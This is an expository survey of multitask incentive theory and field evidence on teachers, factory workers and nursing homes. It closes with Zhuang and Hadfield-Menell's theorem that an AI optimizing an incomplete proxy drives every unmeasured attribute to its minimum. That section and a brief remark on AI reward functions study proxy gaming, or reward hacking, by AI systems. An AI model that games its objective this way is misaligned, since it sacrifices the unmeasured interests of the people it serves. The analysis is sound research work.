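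### Grouping tasks by how measurable they are

The last remedy is to redesign the job. Holmström and Milgrom consider an employer dividing many small tasks, some easy to measure and some hard, between two identical workers. They find that the workers should never share responsibility for a task. Any worker rewarded for a task bears the risk from noise in its measurement, so if two workers share it, the employer pays for the same risk twice.

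One worker should then take all the hard-to-measure tasks and the other all the easy-to-measure ones. Within a job, the rates must be equal after adjusting for how strongly each measure responds to effort, or the worker will neglect the tasks that pay less. The cost of the noise in each task rises with the square of that common rate. For a task with an error variance of 10, the cost is 3.2r in a job with a rate of 0.8 but only 0.2r in a job with a rate of 0.2. Noisy tasks therefore belong together in a job with weak incentives. The worker in that job should also put in less effort than the other, even though the two were identical to begin with.

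The school would then have one teacher who earns a bonus for reading and arithmetic, and another who handles projects and discussion on a flat salary. Holmström mentions that the economist Derek Neal has proposed more specialization of this kind.

Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks among workers. A machinist who makes parts, for example, can always work faster by taking less care, and the employer can't assign the care to someone else. They also assume that the measurement errors are independent. If the errors in two tasks tend to move together, giving the tasks to different workers also lets the employer filter out some of the luck by comparing their results.

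Later models give different sorting rules. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, assumes that workers do nothing without incentive pay. That makes a flat salary much less attractive, and it can be better to give each worker some of the easily measured tasks. Corts also shows why a firm might make people jointly accountable. Suppose two salespeople serve two customers, and the firm sees only total sales to each customer, which depend more on persuasion than on after-sales care. If each salesperson handles one customer alone, a single commission rate has to cover both activities and can't suit both. If one persuades both customers and the other provides the after-sales care, the firm can set a separate rate for each person, but each then bears the risk in both sales figures. Teams work better when the multitask problem is severe, and individual accountability works better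 when risk is the larger concern.

Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, agrees that firms narrow jobs to stop workers from gaming their measures, but finds less reason to do so when the tasks are closer substitutes, the reverse of the 1991 result. His model assumes that workers are indifferent to risk and can lose only a limited amount. Intrinsic motivation also weakens the case for narrow jobs in his model. The advice to separate tasks is therefore less secure than the advice to weaken the bonus, because it depends on assumptions about risk and motivation that a district would find hard to check.

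Specialist teachers would also share one class and one school day, so whoever draws up the timetable must divide the hours between arithmetic and projects. If that person's rating depends on the test scores, they have the same incentive to favor arithmetic as one teacher handling both would.

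## Distorted measures: Baker's model of a misaligned proxy

In the Holmström–Milgrom model, a bonus does harm because the rewarded work makes other work harder for the agent. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes a different problem at the auto-repair shops of the American retailer Sears. Sears paid its mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs. They would have had the same reason to do this even with unlimited time and energy. California officials prepared to close the shops statewide, and Sears abolished the pay plan in 1992.

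George Baker had already modeled this kind of failure in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). He showed that when pay depends on something other than the principal's objective, the contract generally falls short of the ideal even if the agent doesn't mind risk. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie gave the problem its most widely used mathematical form in 1994. Economists use the term "distortion" for the mismatch between the direction in which the proxy pushes effort and the direction the principal would choose. In Feltham and Xie's model, these directions are vectors, and the loss depends on the angle between them.

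### The angle between measure and value

The agent chooses a list of actions, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ = 0 is the level she would choose without a bonus. One unit of action i is worth fᵢ to the principal and raises the measure by gᵢ. The true value of her work is f·a = f₁a₁ + … + fₙaₙ, and the measure is g·a plus noise with variance σ². She earns a salary plus b times the measure, so b is the incentive strength that the previous section called α.

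The agent's cost is ½|a|², half the sum of the squared actions. The marginal cost of each action equals its own level, so doing more of one doesn't make another harder. This rules out the effort substitution that the Holmström–Milgrom results depend on.

As in the previous section, the agent sets each marginal cost, here aᵢ, equal to what the action pays, bgᵢ, so she chooses a = bg. The principal can make her go further by raising b, but always in the direction of g. With r again standing for the agent's dislike of risk, the surplus is

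b(f·g) − ½b²(|g|² + rσ²)

and it is largest at

b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

At that bonus the surplus is ½(f·g)²/(|g|² + rσ²). A principal who could dictate every action would choose a = f and get ½|f|². Since f·g equals |f||g|cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g, dividing the first surplus by the second gives

share of the attainable surplus = cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

The first factor is the loss from distortion and the second is the loss from risk. Without noise, the share is cos²θ. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, splits the noiseless b* similarly into |f|/|g| and cos θ. The ratio |f|/|g| is only a matter of units. If a school district reports test scores out of 1,000 instead of 100, it should pay a tenth as much per point, and nothing is lost.

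The table gives five cases without noise.

| Value f | Measure g | Angle | Best b | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 0° | 0.5 | 100% |
| (1, 1) | (1, 3) | 27° | 0.4 | 80% |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 45° | 1 | 50% |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 60° | 0.5 | 25% |
| (1, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 1) | 90° | 0 | 0% |

The third row shows an incomplete proxy. The principal values both actions equally, but the measure captures only the first. At b = 1 the agent chooses (1, 0), which is worth 1 and costs her ½, so the surplus is ½. The ideal choice, (1, 1), is worth 2 and costs 1, for a surplus of 1. The bonus achieves only half the possible surplus, but it does no harm, because the agent would also choose zero for the second action without it. The best bonus pays the full value of the measured action. In Proposition 1 of Holmström and Milgrom, a flat fee is best for a similar-looking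 job only because the tasks compete for the agent's attention.

In the fourth row the agent has a third action, which raises the measure but is worth nothing. At b = 0.5 she chooses (½, 0, ½). Her useful work is worth ½ and the contract has to cover a total cost of ¼, half of it from gaming, so the surplus is ¼. At b = 1 she chooses (1, 0, 1), which is worth 1 and costs 1, so the surplus is zero, and any larger bonus is worse than none.

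The last row is closer to the Sears case, because an invented repair damages the firm's reputation. If that damage exactly cancels the gain from an honest repair, no bonus is worth paying. Baker and colleagues think the harm to Sears's reputation was plausibly much larger than the short-run profit. They give no figures, so we can't tell from this case whether reducing the commission would have been better than abolishing it.

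This simple model can't produce proxy overoptimization in the strict sense. The value of the agent's work is b(f·g), which is linear in b, so stronger incentives either keep raising it or lower it from the start. If they raise it, the surplus can still peak and then fall, but only because the agent's costs eventually rise faster than the value. For the value itself to rise and then fall, it must be nonlinear in b, for example if the first few invented repairs go unnoticed but later ones lead the state of California to intervene.

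### One number can be enough

In the first row of the table, reducing a complicated job to a single number does no harm, although people who dislike targets often object to it. The measure rises with everything the principal values, in the right proportions, and with nothing else, so paying for it gets the agent to do exactly what the principal would have asked for.

The proportions do matter. In the second row, the measure counts the second action three times as heavily as the first, and a fifth of the surplus is lost. But small errors reduce the surplus only slightly, and a measure that is 10 degrees off loses only about 3 percent.

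A principal can also combine several measures, which is the "diversity" in the title of Feltham and Xie's *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations*. Suppose an auditor can separately measure the useless third action in the fourth row. The principal can then subtract the audit result from the original measure, which leaves (1, 0, 0) and raises the share achieved from a quarter to a half. To get the rest, she needs some measure of the second action.

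### What past correlation leaves out

Gibbons credits Baker with showing why it can be misleading to choose a measure because it has moved closely with value in the past. His example is a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price, which may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the stock price also reflects long-run ones, so a manager whose pay depends on earnings has a reason to neglect the long run.

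Under a flat salary, every agent in the model chooses a = 0, so all the variation in past data comes from luck. If the same luck affects value and measure, they correlate perfectly even when f is (1, 0) and g is (0, 1), where paying for the measure does nothing to raise value. If f and g are identical but the luck is independent, the correlation is zero, yet the measure is ideal for an agent who doesn't mind risk. Past correlation therefore mostly shows what the measure and the value have in common when nobody is trying to move the measure. This raises a similar question about whether AI reward functions that correlate with the true objective before training remain useful once they are optimized.

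A district can learn more from a trial. If it introduces a small bonus b, the measure rises by b|g|² and the value by b(f·g). The rise in value divided by the rise in the measure is f·g/|g|², which is the best bonus when there is no noise. So if each extra point on the test came with $40 of extra value to the district, it should pay $40 a point. The rule also works when the tasks interact, and it gives the best rate in all three columns of the previous section's table.

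However, somebody has to assess the true value during the trial, including the writing and the curiosity. A district might afford that in ten schools for one year. It would also have to assume that teachers respond to a large bonus as they do to a small one, which is doubtful if they need time to discover how to game the test.

### When some tasks are harder than others

Gibbons concludes that "alignment is more important than noise." The formula does not support a claim this strong, because the two losses multiply and either can be larger. For example, a perfectly aligned measure with g = (1, 1) and rσ² = 2 achieves half the surplus, the same as the noiseless but incomplete measure in the third row. Earlier in his survey, Gibbons sets risk aversion aside, which makes noise harmless by assumption. That is reasonable for contracts between large firms, his main subject, but less so for a teacher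 who relies on a steady income.

The model also assumes that every action is equally hard. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics…*, drops this assumption. He shows that, among measures with the same signal-to-noise ratio, |g|²/σ², an aligned one is sure to be best regardless of what the principal values only when all tasks are equally hard and effort on one doesn't make another harder or easier.

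Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, but the marginal cost of the first rises four times as fast. If r equals the signal-to-noise ratio, the best measure gives the easier task two and a half times as much weight as the harder one. Weight on the easier task draws more effort from the agent for the same risk, which justifies some misallocation. To design such a measure, the principal has to know the agent's costs, and Schnedler points out that a manager has an incentive to misrepresent them.

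Without noise, an aligned measure remains ideal whatever the costs, but for a misaligned one, the costs change the angle. If the first action in the third row is four times as costly as the second, the share achieved falls from a half to a fifth, because the measure covers the part of the job where there is now less to gain.

Competition between tasks also changes the angle. The general formula replaces f·g with fᵀ[Cᵢⱼ]⁻¹g, where [Cᵢⱼ] is the previous section's matrix of second derivatives of the cost, and adjusts |f|² and |g|² in the same way. For the teacher whose activities are substitutes, the adjusted product is zero, so the test is at a right angle to what the district wants, which is why her best bonus was zero. With quadratic costs, then, Baker's model and Holmström and Milgrom's are the same model, except that Baker's puts the distortion in the measure rather than in the agent's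 costs.

### Adding a supervisor's judgment

A supervisor in a repair shop can often tell a necessary repair from an invented one, even if she couldn't prove it in court. Baker and colleagues ask how a firm should combine such judgments with an objective measure.

The starting point is Baker's 1992 model, in which effort raises the measure more on some days than on others. A unit of effort adds 1 to expected value every day, but adds μ to the expected measure, where μ averages 1. The worker sees μ before deciding how hard to work, and the firm doesn't. The best objective bonus is 1/(1 + var μ). If μ is ½ on half the days and 1½ on the rest, its variance is ¼ and the best bonus is 0.8. The worker then puts in 0.4 times the ideal effort on low-μ days and 1.2 times the ideal on high-μ days. This is the angle model with days in place of actions, and the angle between (1, 1) and (½, 1½) again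 gives 80 percent of the attainable surplus.

If the supervisor can observe the worker's true contribution, the firm can promise a discretionary bonus, d, for each unit of it. At d = 1, the worker would put in the ideal effort every day. At a smaller d, the best objective bonus is (1 − d)/(1 + var μ), so the firm uses the performance measure only for the part of the incentive that the discretionary bonus doesn't provide.

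But no court can enforce the promise, and the firm can always save money by declaring good work bad. It will pay only if the bonus is smaller than the present value of the profits it would lose once workers stopped believing it. The better the firm could manage with the objective measure alone, the less it would lose. If the objective measure is good enough, the firm has so little to lose that workers can't trust any discretionary bonus.

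Improving the objective measure can greatly reduce the surplus achieved. In one of the numerical illustrations, with a discount rate of 8 percent, the objective measure alone would achieve 25 percent of the attainable surplus (before subtracting what the worker could earn elsewhere). A discretionary bonus of 0.72 is then credible, and together they achieve 94 percent. Once the objective measure alone would achieve 52 percent, no discretionary bonus is credible. Improving the measure from 25 to 52 percent would therefore reduce the combined result from 94 to 52 percent.

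The result reverses if the objective measure is so poor that the firm would have to shut down without its workers' trust. A better measure then makes the relationship more valuable, but the firm still couldn't operate without that trust, so it can credibly promise a larger discretionary bonus. At a discount rate of 9 percent, there is a range in which neither a discretionary bonus nor one based on the objective measure is feasible alone, but the two together are.

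Baker and colleagues offer Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, as an example of measures and judgment supporting each other. About half of a worker's pay came from piece rates and half from a year-end bonus based on a supervisor's rating of dependability, quality, output, ideas and cooperation. The bonuses came to about half of the company's profits before tax and bonuses, so it was strongly tempted not to pay them. But its workers were more than twice as productive as the industry average, which made their trust worth keeping. The example fits the model, but it is only one unusually successful company, and its productivity could have come from its hiring or culture as much as from combining piece rates with bonuses.

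The firm can also use judgment to correct the objective measure after the fact. If it learns μ at the end of the period, it can pay 1/μ per unit of the measure, which is 2 on days when the measure was hard to move and ⅔ on days when it was easy. Effort is then ideal on both kinds of day. The firm has to be vague about the rate in advance, and it is most tempted to break its promise on the hard days, when it owes the most. Guaranteeing part of the rate in writing reduces that temptation but causes some distortion on the easiest days. At a composite law firm in one of the case studies, the pay committee looked at billable hours, fees collected and similar data without publishing any weights, because it worried that partners would tailor their work to the formula.

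All this assumes that the supervisor judges well. A supervisor's rating is also a proxy, and workers can learn what pleases her as easily as they learn what is on a test. When Baker and colleagues account for this distortion, the best plan relies less on judgment and more on the objective measure. They suggest using several evaluators, as university tenure committees do, since a candidate can't easily cater to everyone's preferences at once. That works if the evaluators' biases are independent. If they all favor research over teaching, adding another professor with the same preference won't correct the bias.

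## What happens when people are paid on part of their job

The multitask model is awkward to test on people because the researcher has to measure a part of the job that the employer doesn't. If workers think the employer can see the unrewarded part, they may keep putting effort into it for fear of a reprimand.

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) used secret inspectors to measure the quality of factory workers' output. The experiment ran between 2009 and 2012 in five factories in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clocks. Managers counted each worker's output, but they checked at most 5 percent of it for defects and kept no record of who had made which piece. The inspectors checked every piece, out of the workers' sight, and knew who had made it.

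After a baseline period, each worker spent about one day with a bonus and one without, in random order. The bonus paid a set amount for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24 percent above baseline output. It added about 40 percent to base pay. On the day without a bonus, workers got only a letter encouraging them to work hard.

Output per hour was 16 percent higher with the bonus than with the letter alone, but the defect rate (the share of possible mistakes that a worker actually made) rose by an estimated 72 percent. Holmström and Milgrom's model implies this kind of effort substitution when two activities compete for a worker's attention.

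The 72 percent estimate sounds worse than the change was, because defects were rare, averaging 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. The estimate also comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a tiny constant to every observation. As a result, a single mistake in an otherwise perfect hour counts as an enormous increase. They report an effect in the same direction with other constants and without the logarithm, so the decline in quality is probably real, but its size is less certain.

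Suppose each piece offers one chance for a mistake. On the raw averages, workers who made 1,000 pieces with the letter, 12 of them defective, would make about 1,160 with the bonus, 19 of them defective. The factory gets about 150 more good pieces and 7 more bad ones. Unless a bad clock does a lot of harm, the cost of the bonus is a bigger problem than the extra defects, since paying 40 percent more for 16 percent more output raises the labor cost of each piece by about a fifth. The letter cost almost nothing and raised output by 9 percent over the baseline.

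Nearly all the increase in defects came from the three factories that paid a flat hourly wage. The bonus raised output there by 29 percent and the defect rate by 97 percent. In the two factories that already paid by the piece, output rose by less than 4 percent and the defect rate didn't change significantly. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to rising marginal costs of effort, since a worker who already hurries for her piece rate finds it hard to go faster and the same bonus therefore affects her less.

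That is plausible, but it makes the piece-rate factories a weak test. The bonus hardly changed how fast those workers worked, so it had little chance to change the quality of their work. In the model, a piece rate lowers quality as soon as the firm introduces it, so these workers may have become less careful long before the inspectors arrived. Comparing defect rates between factories wouldn't show this, because the factories gave their workers different tasks.

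### Report cards for nursing homes

Concern for reputation can influence effort in the same way as a bonus. In the United States, the Nursing Home Quality Initiative required some aspects of nursing homes' quality to be reported to the public. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores then improved on the reported measures and got worse on the unreported ones. Customers had begun to respond to the published measures, so the homes had a commercial reason to concentrate on them. Lu found no evidence that homes cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they redirected effort instead of reducing it.

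Nursing home report cards are closer to ordinary business than a one-day bonus, but the evidence on them is less secure. They were mandatory, so there was no randomly chosen group of homes without them, and other changes in the industry could explain part of the shift. Some of the improvement in published scores may also be false. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of ratings and self-reporting in nursing homes, treats inaccurate reporting as a strong possibility, although it has no direct evidence of it. Lu (2023) told the US Senate's aging committee that homes can also improve their report cards by choosing patients who will make the scores look good.

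### Raising the score without the learning

In 1996, Chicago's public school system began to put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national norm on a standardized reading test. From 1997, it also made pupils in some grades repeat the year if they scored too low. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who cheated, for example by changing pupils' answer sheets.

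Jacob and Levitt had pupils' answers to every test question in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000, and they looked for two signs of cheating. One was a jump in a class's scores in one year, followed by unusually little growth, or a fall, in the next. The other was suspicious answers, such as many pupils in a class giving the same unlikely answers to a run of questions. Either can happen without cheating, and in most classes the two signs had little relation to each other. But large jumps and reversals were far more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. From this excess, they estimated that there was serious cheating in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method caught fewer than 60 percent of cases when they simulated a teacher correcting six answers for half the class.

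In 2002 the school system let researchers retest over 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the normal test. The classes the researchers most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, these classes lost 16.2 of those points. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept all of their gains in reading.

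Teachers' cheating responded to incentives. For a class whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, one of the two new policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the other by 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 percent. Cheating didn't increase significantly in classes with strong pupils, who were in little danger from either policy. It was also 65 percent less likely in classes that combined two grades, presumably because teachers would have had to work from two different sets of answers, which is harder. These responses are large for such mild incentives. Neither policy changed teachers' pay, and although the city could replace the staff of a failing school, it didn't do this at any elementary school on probation in those years.

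It is less clear how much the cheating harmed the pupils. On the retest, the classes most suspected of cheating had still learned about as much over the year as the average class, slightly less in reading and slightly more in math. In those classes, the cheating did more to distort the city's information than to reduce what pupils learned. In a second group, which Jacob and Levitt had identified as probable cases of bad teachers hiding poor results, pupils had made only about half the normal progress. But the bad teaching may have led to the cheating, rather than the reverse.

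Teachers in Kenya found an easy, legal way to raise the exam scores that determined whether they won prizes. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a program in which a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 schools, randomly chosen from 100 in the west of the country. The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary and depended on the whole school's results in the government's district exams in 1998 and 1999. To discourage teachers from letting weak pupils drop out, the charity gave any pupil who missed an exam a very low mark. In most subjects this was 15 out of 100, compared with the 25 or so that a pupil would have earned by guessing.

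By the second year, schools in the program scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the prize formula. (A gain of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.) About two-thirds of the schools' increase came from persuading more pupils to take the exam. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, but the dropout rate, which the penalty was supposed to reduce, stayed the same. Scores on the government exam rose by about 0.14 standard deviations, while scores on a separate exam with no prizes attached were almost identical to those in other schools. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the gap between the two exams was due to chance.

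The teachers' behavior fits the narrower interpretation. They held more exam-preparation sessions, but they missed school as often as teachers elsewhere, about 20 percent of the time. In a survey, three-quarters of the teachers said the program had led them to assign more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference. The prizes seem to have improved little besides exam attendance and exam technique, but Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that anything else got worse. In Baker's model, this corresponds to an agent who adds an action nearly useless to the principal without reducing the useful ones.

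Rewarding teachers for test scores can raise scores much more on the rewarded test than on an unrewarded one. Glewwe and colleagues cite Daniel Koretz's estimate that an incentive program in Kentucky raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, and by much less on another test.

### When the unrewarded work improves

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, got a much better result from modest bonuses in rural India. They randomly divided 300 government primary schools in Andhra Pradesh into three equal groups. In the first group, teachers received individual bonuses. In the second, all teachers in a school received the same bonus, and in the third, teachers received none. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average math and language scores, though in the first year only improvement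 above a threshold counted. The researchers set the rate so that the average bonus would be about 3 percent of annual salary.

After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in math and 0.17 ahead in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although teachers earned no bonus for either subject. The gains in math and language seem to reflect more than test technique, because pupils did better on new questions as well as repeated ones, and on questions that presented a familiar idea in an unfamiliar way. The gains were also larger for pupils who spent longer in the program. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) reports that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus were ahead by 0.54 in math and 0.35 in language.

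Muralidharan and Sundararaman found that, once they accounted for how much each pupil had improved in math and language, being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to science and social studies scores. The teachers apparently taught those subjects no better than before, but children who could read better learned more from the lessons. The result therefore doesn't show that math and science are complements for the teacher, meaning that teaching one makes teaching the other easier. In Baker's terms, the rewarded work was more closely aligned with what the state wanted than a list of the rewarded subjects would suggest.

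One of the remaining differences, in second-year science, was slightly negative and significant at the 10 percent level. It could easily be chance, or it could be slight effort substitution that the spillover from reading outweighed.

Science and social studies are also fairly easy to test, so the researchers could find out what happened in those subjects by setting two more exams. They couldn't do this for most of what the teacher in the first section might neglect, such as her pupils' curiosity. Any experiment on the unrewarded parts of a job has this limitation, because researchers can only report on the parts they can measure.

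In the experiments in *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage, although the piece rate paid only for quantity. The piece rate itself may have protected quality. The paper's explanation is that workers don't know how well an employer can check quality. An employer who couldn't check it would be foolish to pay by the piece, so workers who see a piece rate infer that this employer can. The 1991 model excludes this inference because its agent already knows exactly what the principal can observe.

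### Why the results differ

Hong and colleagues call the results of earlier research mixed, with fairly weak evidence of a trade-off between quantity and quality. The table compares four studies that measured both a rewarded and an unrewarded part of the job.

| Study | Reward | Rewarded part | Unrewarded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, flat-wage factories | About 40% of base pay, for a day | Output up 29% | Defect rate up 97% |
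| Lu | Reputation and customers | Reported quality improved | Unreported quality declined |
| Glewwe and colleagues | Prizes worth about 2–4% of annual salary | Prize formula up 0.22 standard deviations | No clear change on a separate exam |
| Muralidharan and Sundararaman | Bonuses averaging about 3% of annual salary | Math up 0.27, language up 0.17 | Science up 0.11, social studies up 0.18 |

The size of the reward can't explain all of this, since the Kenyan and Indian rewards were similar relative to pay. Spare time may explain why the unrewarded work didn't suffer in either country. Muralidharan and Sundararaman point out that a quarter of Indian teachers were absent on a given day and fewer than half were teaching, so teachers could work toward a bonus in idle hours without taking time from other lessons. But Kenyan teachers had plenty of idle hours too, so spare time can't explain why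 the unrewarded work improved in only one of the two countries.

The more likely reason for the different results is that scores were easier to raise in Kenya without better teaching. About a fifth of pupils there had been missing the government exam, so a school could gain by getting them to take it. The exam was also mostly multiple choice, which suits coaching. In India, the tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions, outside teams gave them in every school, and the formula paid for every point of improvement by every pupil. Those shortcuts were harder to use there, so teaching better was probably the best way to earn the bonus. Glewwe and colleagues are more cautious and say that the contrast could also come from differences between the countries or in how the researchers measured learning.

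Quality in the factories seems to have depended mainly on whether workers thought anyone could trace a defect to them. In an earlier experiment in one of the same factories, Hossain and List offered a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality the managers could see, and found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues also cite a study in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid academic referees to submit their reports on time. The referees got faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

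In the model, a bonus on one task requires a matching bonus on the other, which is costly if the other task is hard to measure. The referees and factory workers seem not to have needed a matching bonus. They kept up the unrewarded work when someone could connect it with them, perhaps because they expected to deal with the same editor or manager again. Employers might therefore be able to protect quality with occasional checks that identify the worker, without any formula for rewarding it.

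Professional norms are a less reliable protection. Lu found in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* that nonprofit nursing homes shifted quality toward the reported measures as much as for-profit homes did, even though norms might be expected to be strongest in nonprofits, which have no owners to enrich. Norms probably restrained teachers in Chicago, where most classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating, but fear of getting caught would have had the same effect.

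Sometimes the incentive is too weak to test the theory. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two experiments with performance pay for American teachers, in New York and Tennessee, where pupils' learning didn't change. If a bonus doesn't change the rewarded work, finding no harm to other work isn't evidence against effort substitution. Brief trials have a similar problem, because people need time to learn what a formula rewards. In Kenya, the effect on scores under the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second, and some teachers didn't fully understand until the first awards ceremony that absent pupils counted against them.

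### Stronger incentives and weaker motives

A large bonus can do harm even when a small one doesn't. Imagine an Indian teacher who spends three hours of a six-hour day teaching and three drinking tea. For a small math bonus, she might give up an hour of tea to teach more math, and no subject would lose time. If a larger bonus led her to teach four more hours of math, she would have to give up all three hours of tea and take another hour from other subjects. A trial of the small bonus would correctly find no effort substitution, but that result wouldn't hold for the large one. None of these experiments raised the reward in steps to find where the unrewarded work begins to suffer.

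The people in these studies also had reasons to do the unrewarded work. At baseline, the Fujian workers avoided more than 99 percent of possible mistakes, although managers had no way to trace a defect to the person responsible. With a bonus for speed, they still avoided more than 98 percent. They may have been careful out of pride, habit or a vague worry about inspections, or because much of the care takes a practiced worker almost no effort. They behaved very differently from the contractor in Holmström and Milgrom's first proposition, who puts all his attention into the measured task if it is paid at any positive rate.

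These studies are therefore good evidence that a partial reward can shift effort, and that the shift depends on the task, the test and the chance of being checked. We can't use them to estimate what an agent would do without pride, habits or any expectation of meeting the same manager the next day. They also provide little evidence about an agent that doesn't tire, because every worker and teacher in them stopped chasing the measure once a little more of it was no longer worth the trouble, and most stopped early.

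## The theorem that an incomplete objective can be arbitrarily costly

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled the agent as a machine that never stops optimizing the measure and is limited only by the supply of resources in the world. They proved that it drives every unmeasured attribute to its minimum. Under further conditions, the principal's loss can be arbitrarily large.

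The first result is simple and hard to dispute. The second depends on how low the floors are and on how the principal values very bad states, so it applies less widely than the paper's summary suggests.

### An agent that never stops

In the model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the principal values. The true objective U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. The proxy P is also continuous, but it depends on only J < L of the attributes and is strictly increasing in each of those. The other L − J are unmeasured.

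The agent can reach only states in which C(s) ≤ 0. Here C(s) is the resources a state uses minus the resources available, whereas in the Holmström–Milgrom model C was the agent's cost of effort. C also rises strictly with every attribute, so more of any attribute takes more resources. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) interprets the floors as limits from outside the system, such as users changing their behavior or society regulating the system. The California officials who prepared to close Sears's repair shops imposed a floor of this kind. They stopped the damage to customers at a point where the commission plan gave mechanics no reason to stop.

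The agent starts in some initial state and moves continuously through states it can reach. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about its route except that P eventually approaches its highest possible value, or grows without bound if it has none. The results therefore cover any optimization method powerful enough to push P to this limit. But they don't show how long the agent takes to get there or how much harm it does on the way.

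### Why unmeasured attributes end at their floors

According to Theorem 1, if the agent's path converges to some state s*, then every unmeasured attribute is at its floor in s*.

To prove this, suppose that an unmeasured attribute k is above its floor at s*, where the path ends. The agent could lower k by a small amount, ε. This wouldn't change P, which doesn't depend on k, but it would free some resources, because C rises strictly with every attribute. The agent could use those resources to raise some measured attribute j by a small amount, δ, which would raise P above its value at s*. So a path on which P approaches its highest value can't end at s*.

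This agent will make the exchange however bad the terms are. It would give up all of a child's curiosity to raise her test score by a thousandth of a point. By contrast, the teacher in the smooth version of the Holmström–Milgrom model kept a third of her other teaching even at a high bonus, because more test preparation would have taken too much effort.

The proof doesn't use the true objective, so the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, extends the theorem to a proxy that the principal doesn't value and chose only because it had been correlated with something she does value. If she values x and rewards y, the agent reduces x to its minimum to make room for more y, however closely the two were correlated before.

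For the same reason, Theorem 1 alone doesn't imply that the principal loses anything. She might care so little about the unmeasured attributes that the final state is the best one available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this and call the result unsurprising.

### The condition for unlimited loss

Theorem 2 links the final state to the principal's loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization "u-costly" if the true objective ends at or below u whenever the agent drives P to its highest value. If P keeps returning toward its highest value without settling there, the true objective must keep returning to u or lower.

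The following two conditions are equivalent. The first is that, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. The second is that, for every number u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than L attributes, and every unmeasured attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

A compact set includes its own boundary and is bounded in every direction. Because U and C are continuous, the set here always includes its boundary. The condition therefore means that, among states worth at least u to the principal, the available resources don't allow any attribute to increase or decrease without limit. The condition doesn't involve floors, which enter only in the second half of the theorem.

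The main step of the proof is the exchange from Theorem 1. Take any level u, and suppose at first that attribute k has no floor. The set of states worth at least u is compact, so one of them, s′, has the highest P. Lowering k slightly from s′ and using the freed resources to raise a measured attribute gives a state with a higher P, which the agent can reach if the floor on k is low enough. An agent that drives P to its limit must therefore eventually exceed the value of P at s′. Every state it visits after that is worth less than u, because no state worth at least u has a higher P than s′.

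In the other direction, suppose the set isn't compact for some u. Then some attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while the true objective stays at or above u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that the agent can raise to its limit by following such a path, along which the true objective keeps returning to at least u.

In the theorem, the principal first names a level of loss, and some floor is then low enough to produce it. Once the floors are fixed, her loss has a limit, because the true objective can't fall below its value with every attribute at its floor. "Arbitrarily costly" therefore describes either a series of worlds with lower and lower floors or a world in which some unmeasured attribute has no floor.

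Compactness also affects how many proxies are dangerous. Every incomplete proxy can be arbitrarily costly when the condition holds, but when it fails, some still can be, and the choice of proxy matters a great deal. In Neth's example of a case where it fails, the principal values x + 2y, and resources limit x + y to 5. If the proxy is y, the agent gives up x to get more y, as the principal would have asked. If the proxy is x, the agent gives up y, and the final value is 5 plus the floor on y, which falls without limit as that floor falls.

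### Diminishing returns

Compactness is awkward to check directly, so Proposition 1 gives a simpler condition that guarantees it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

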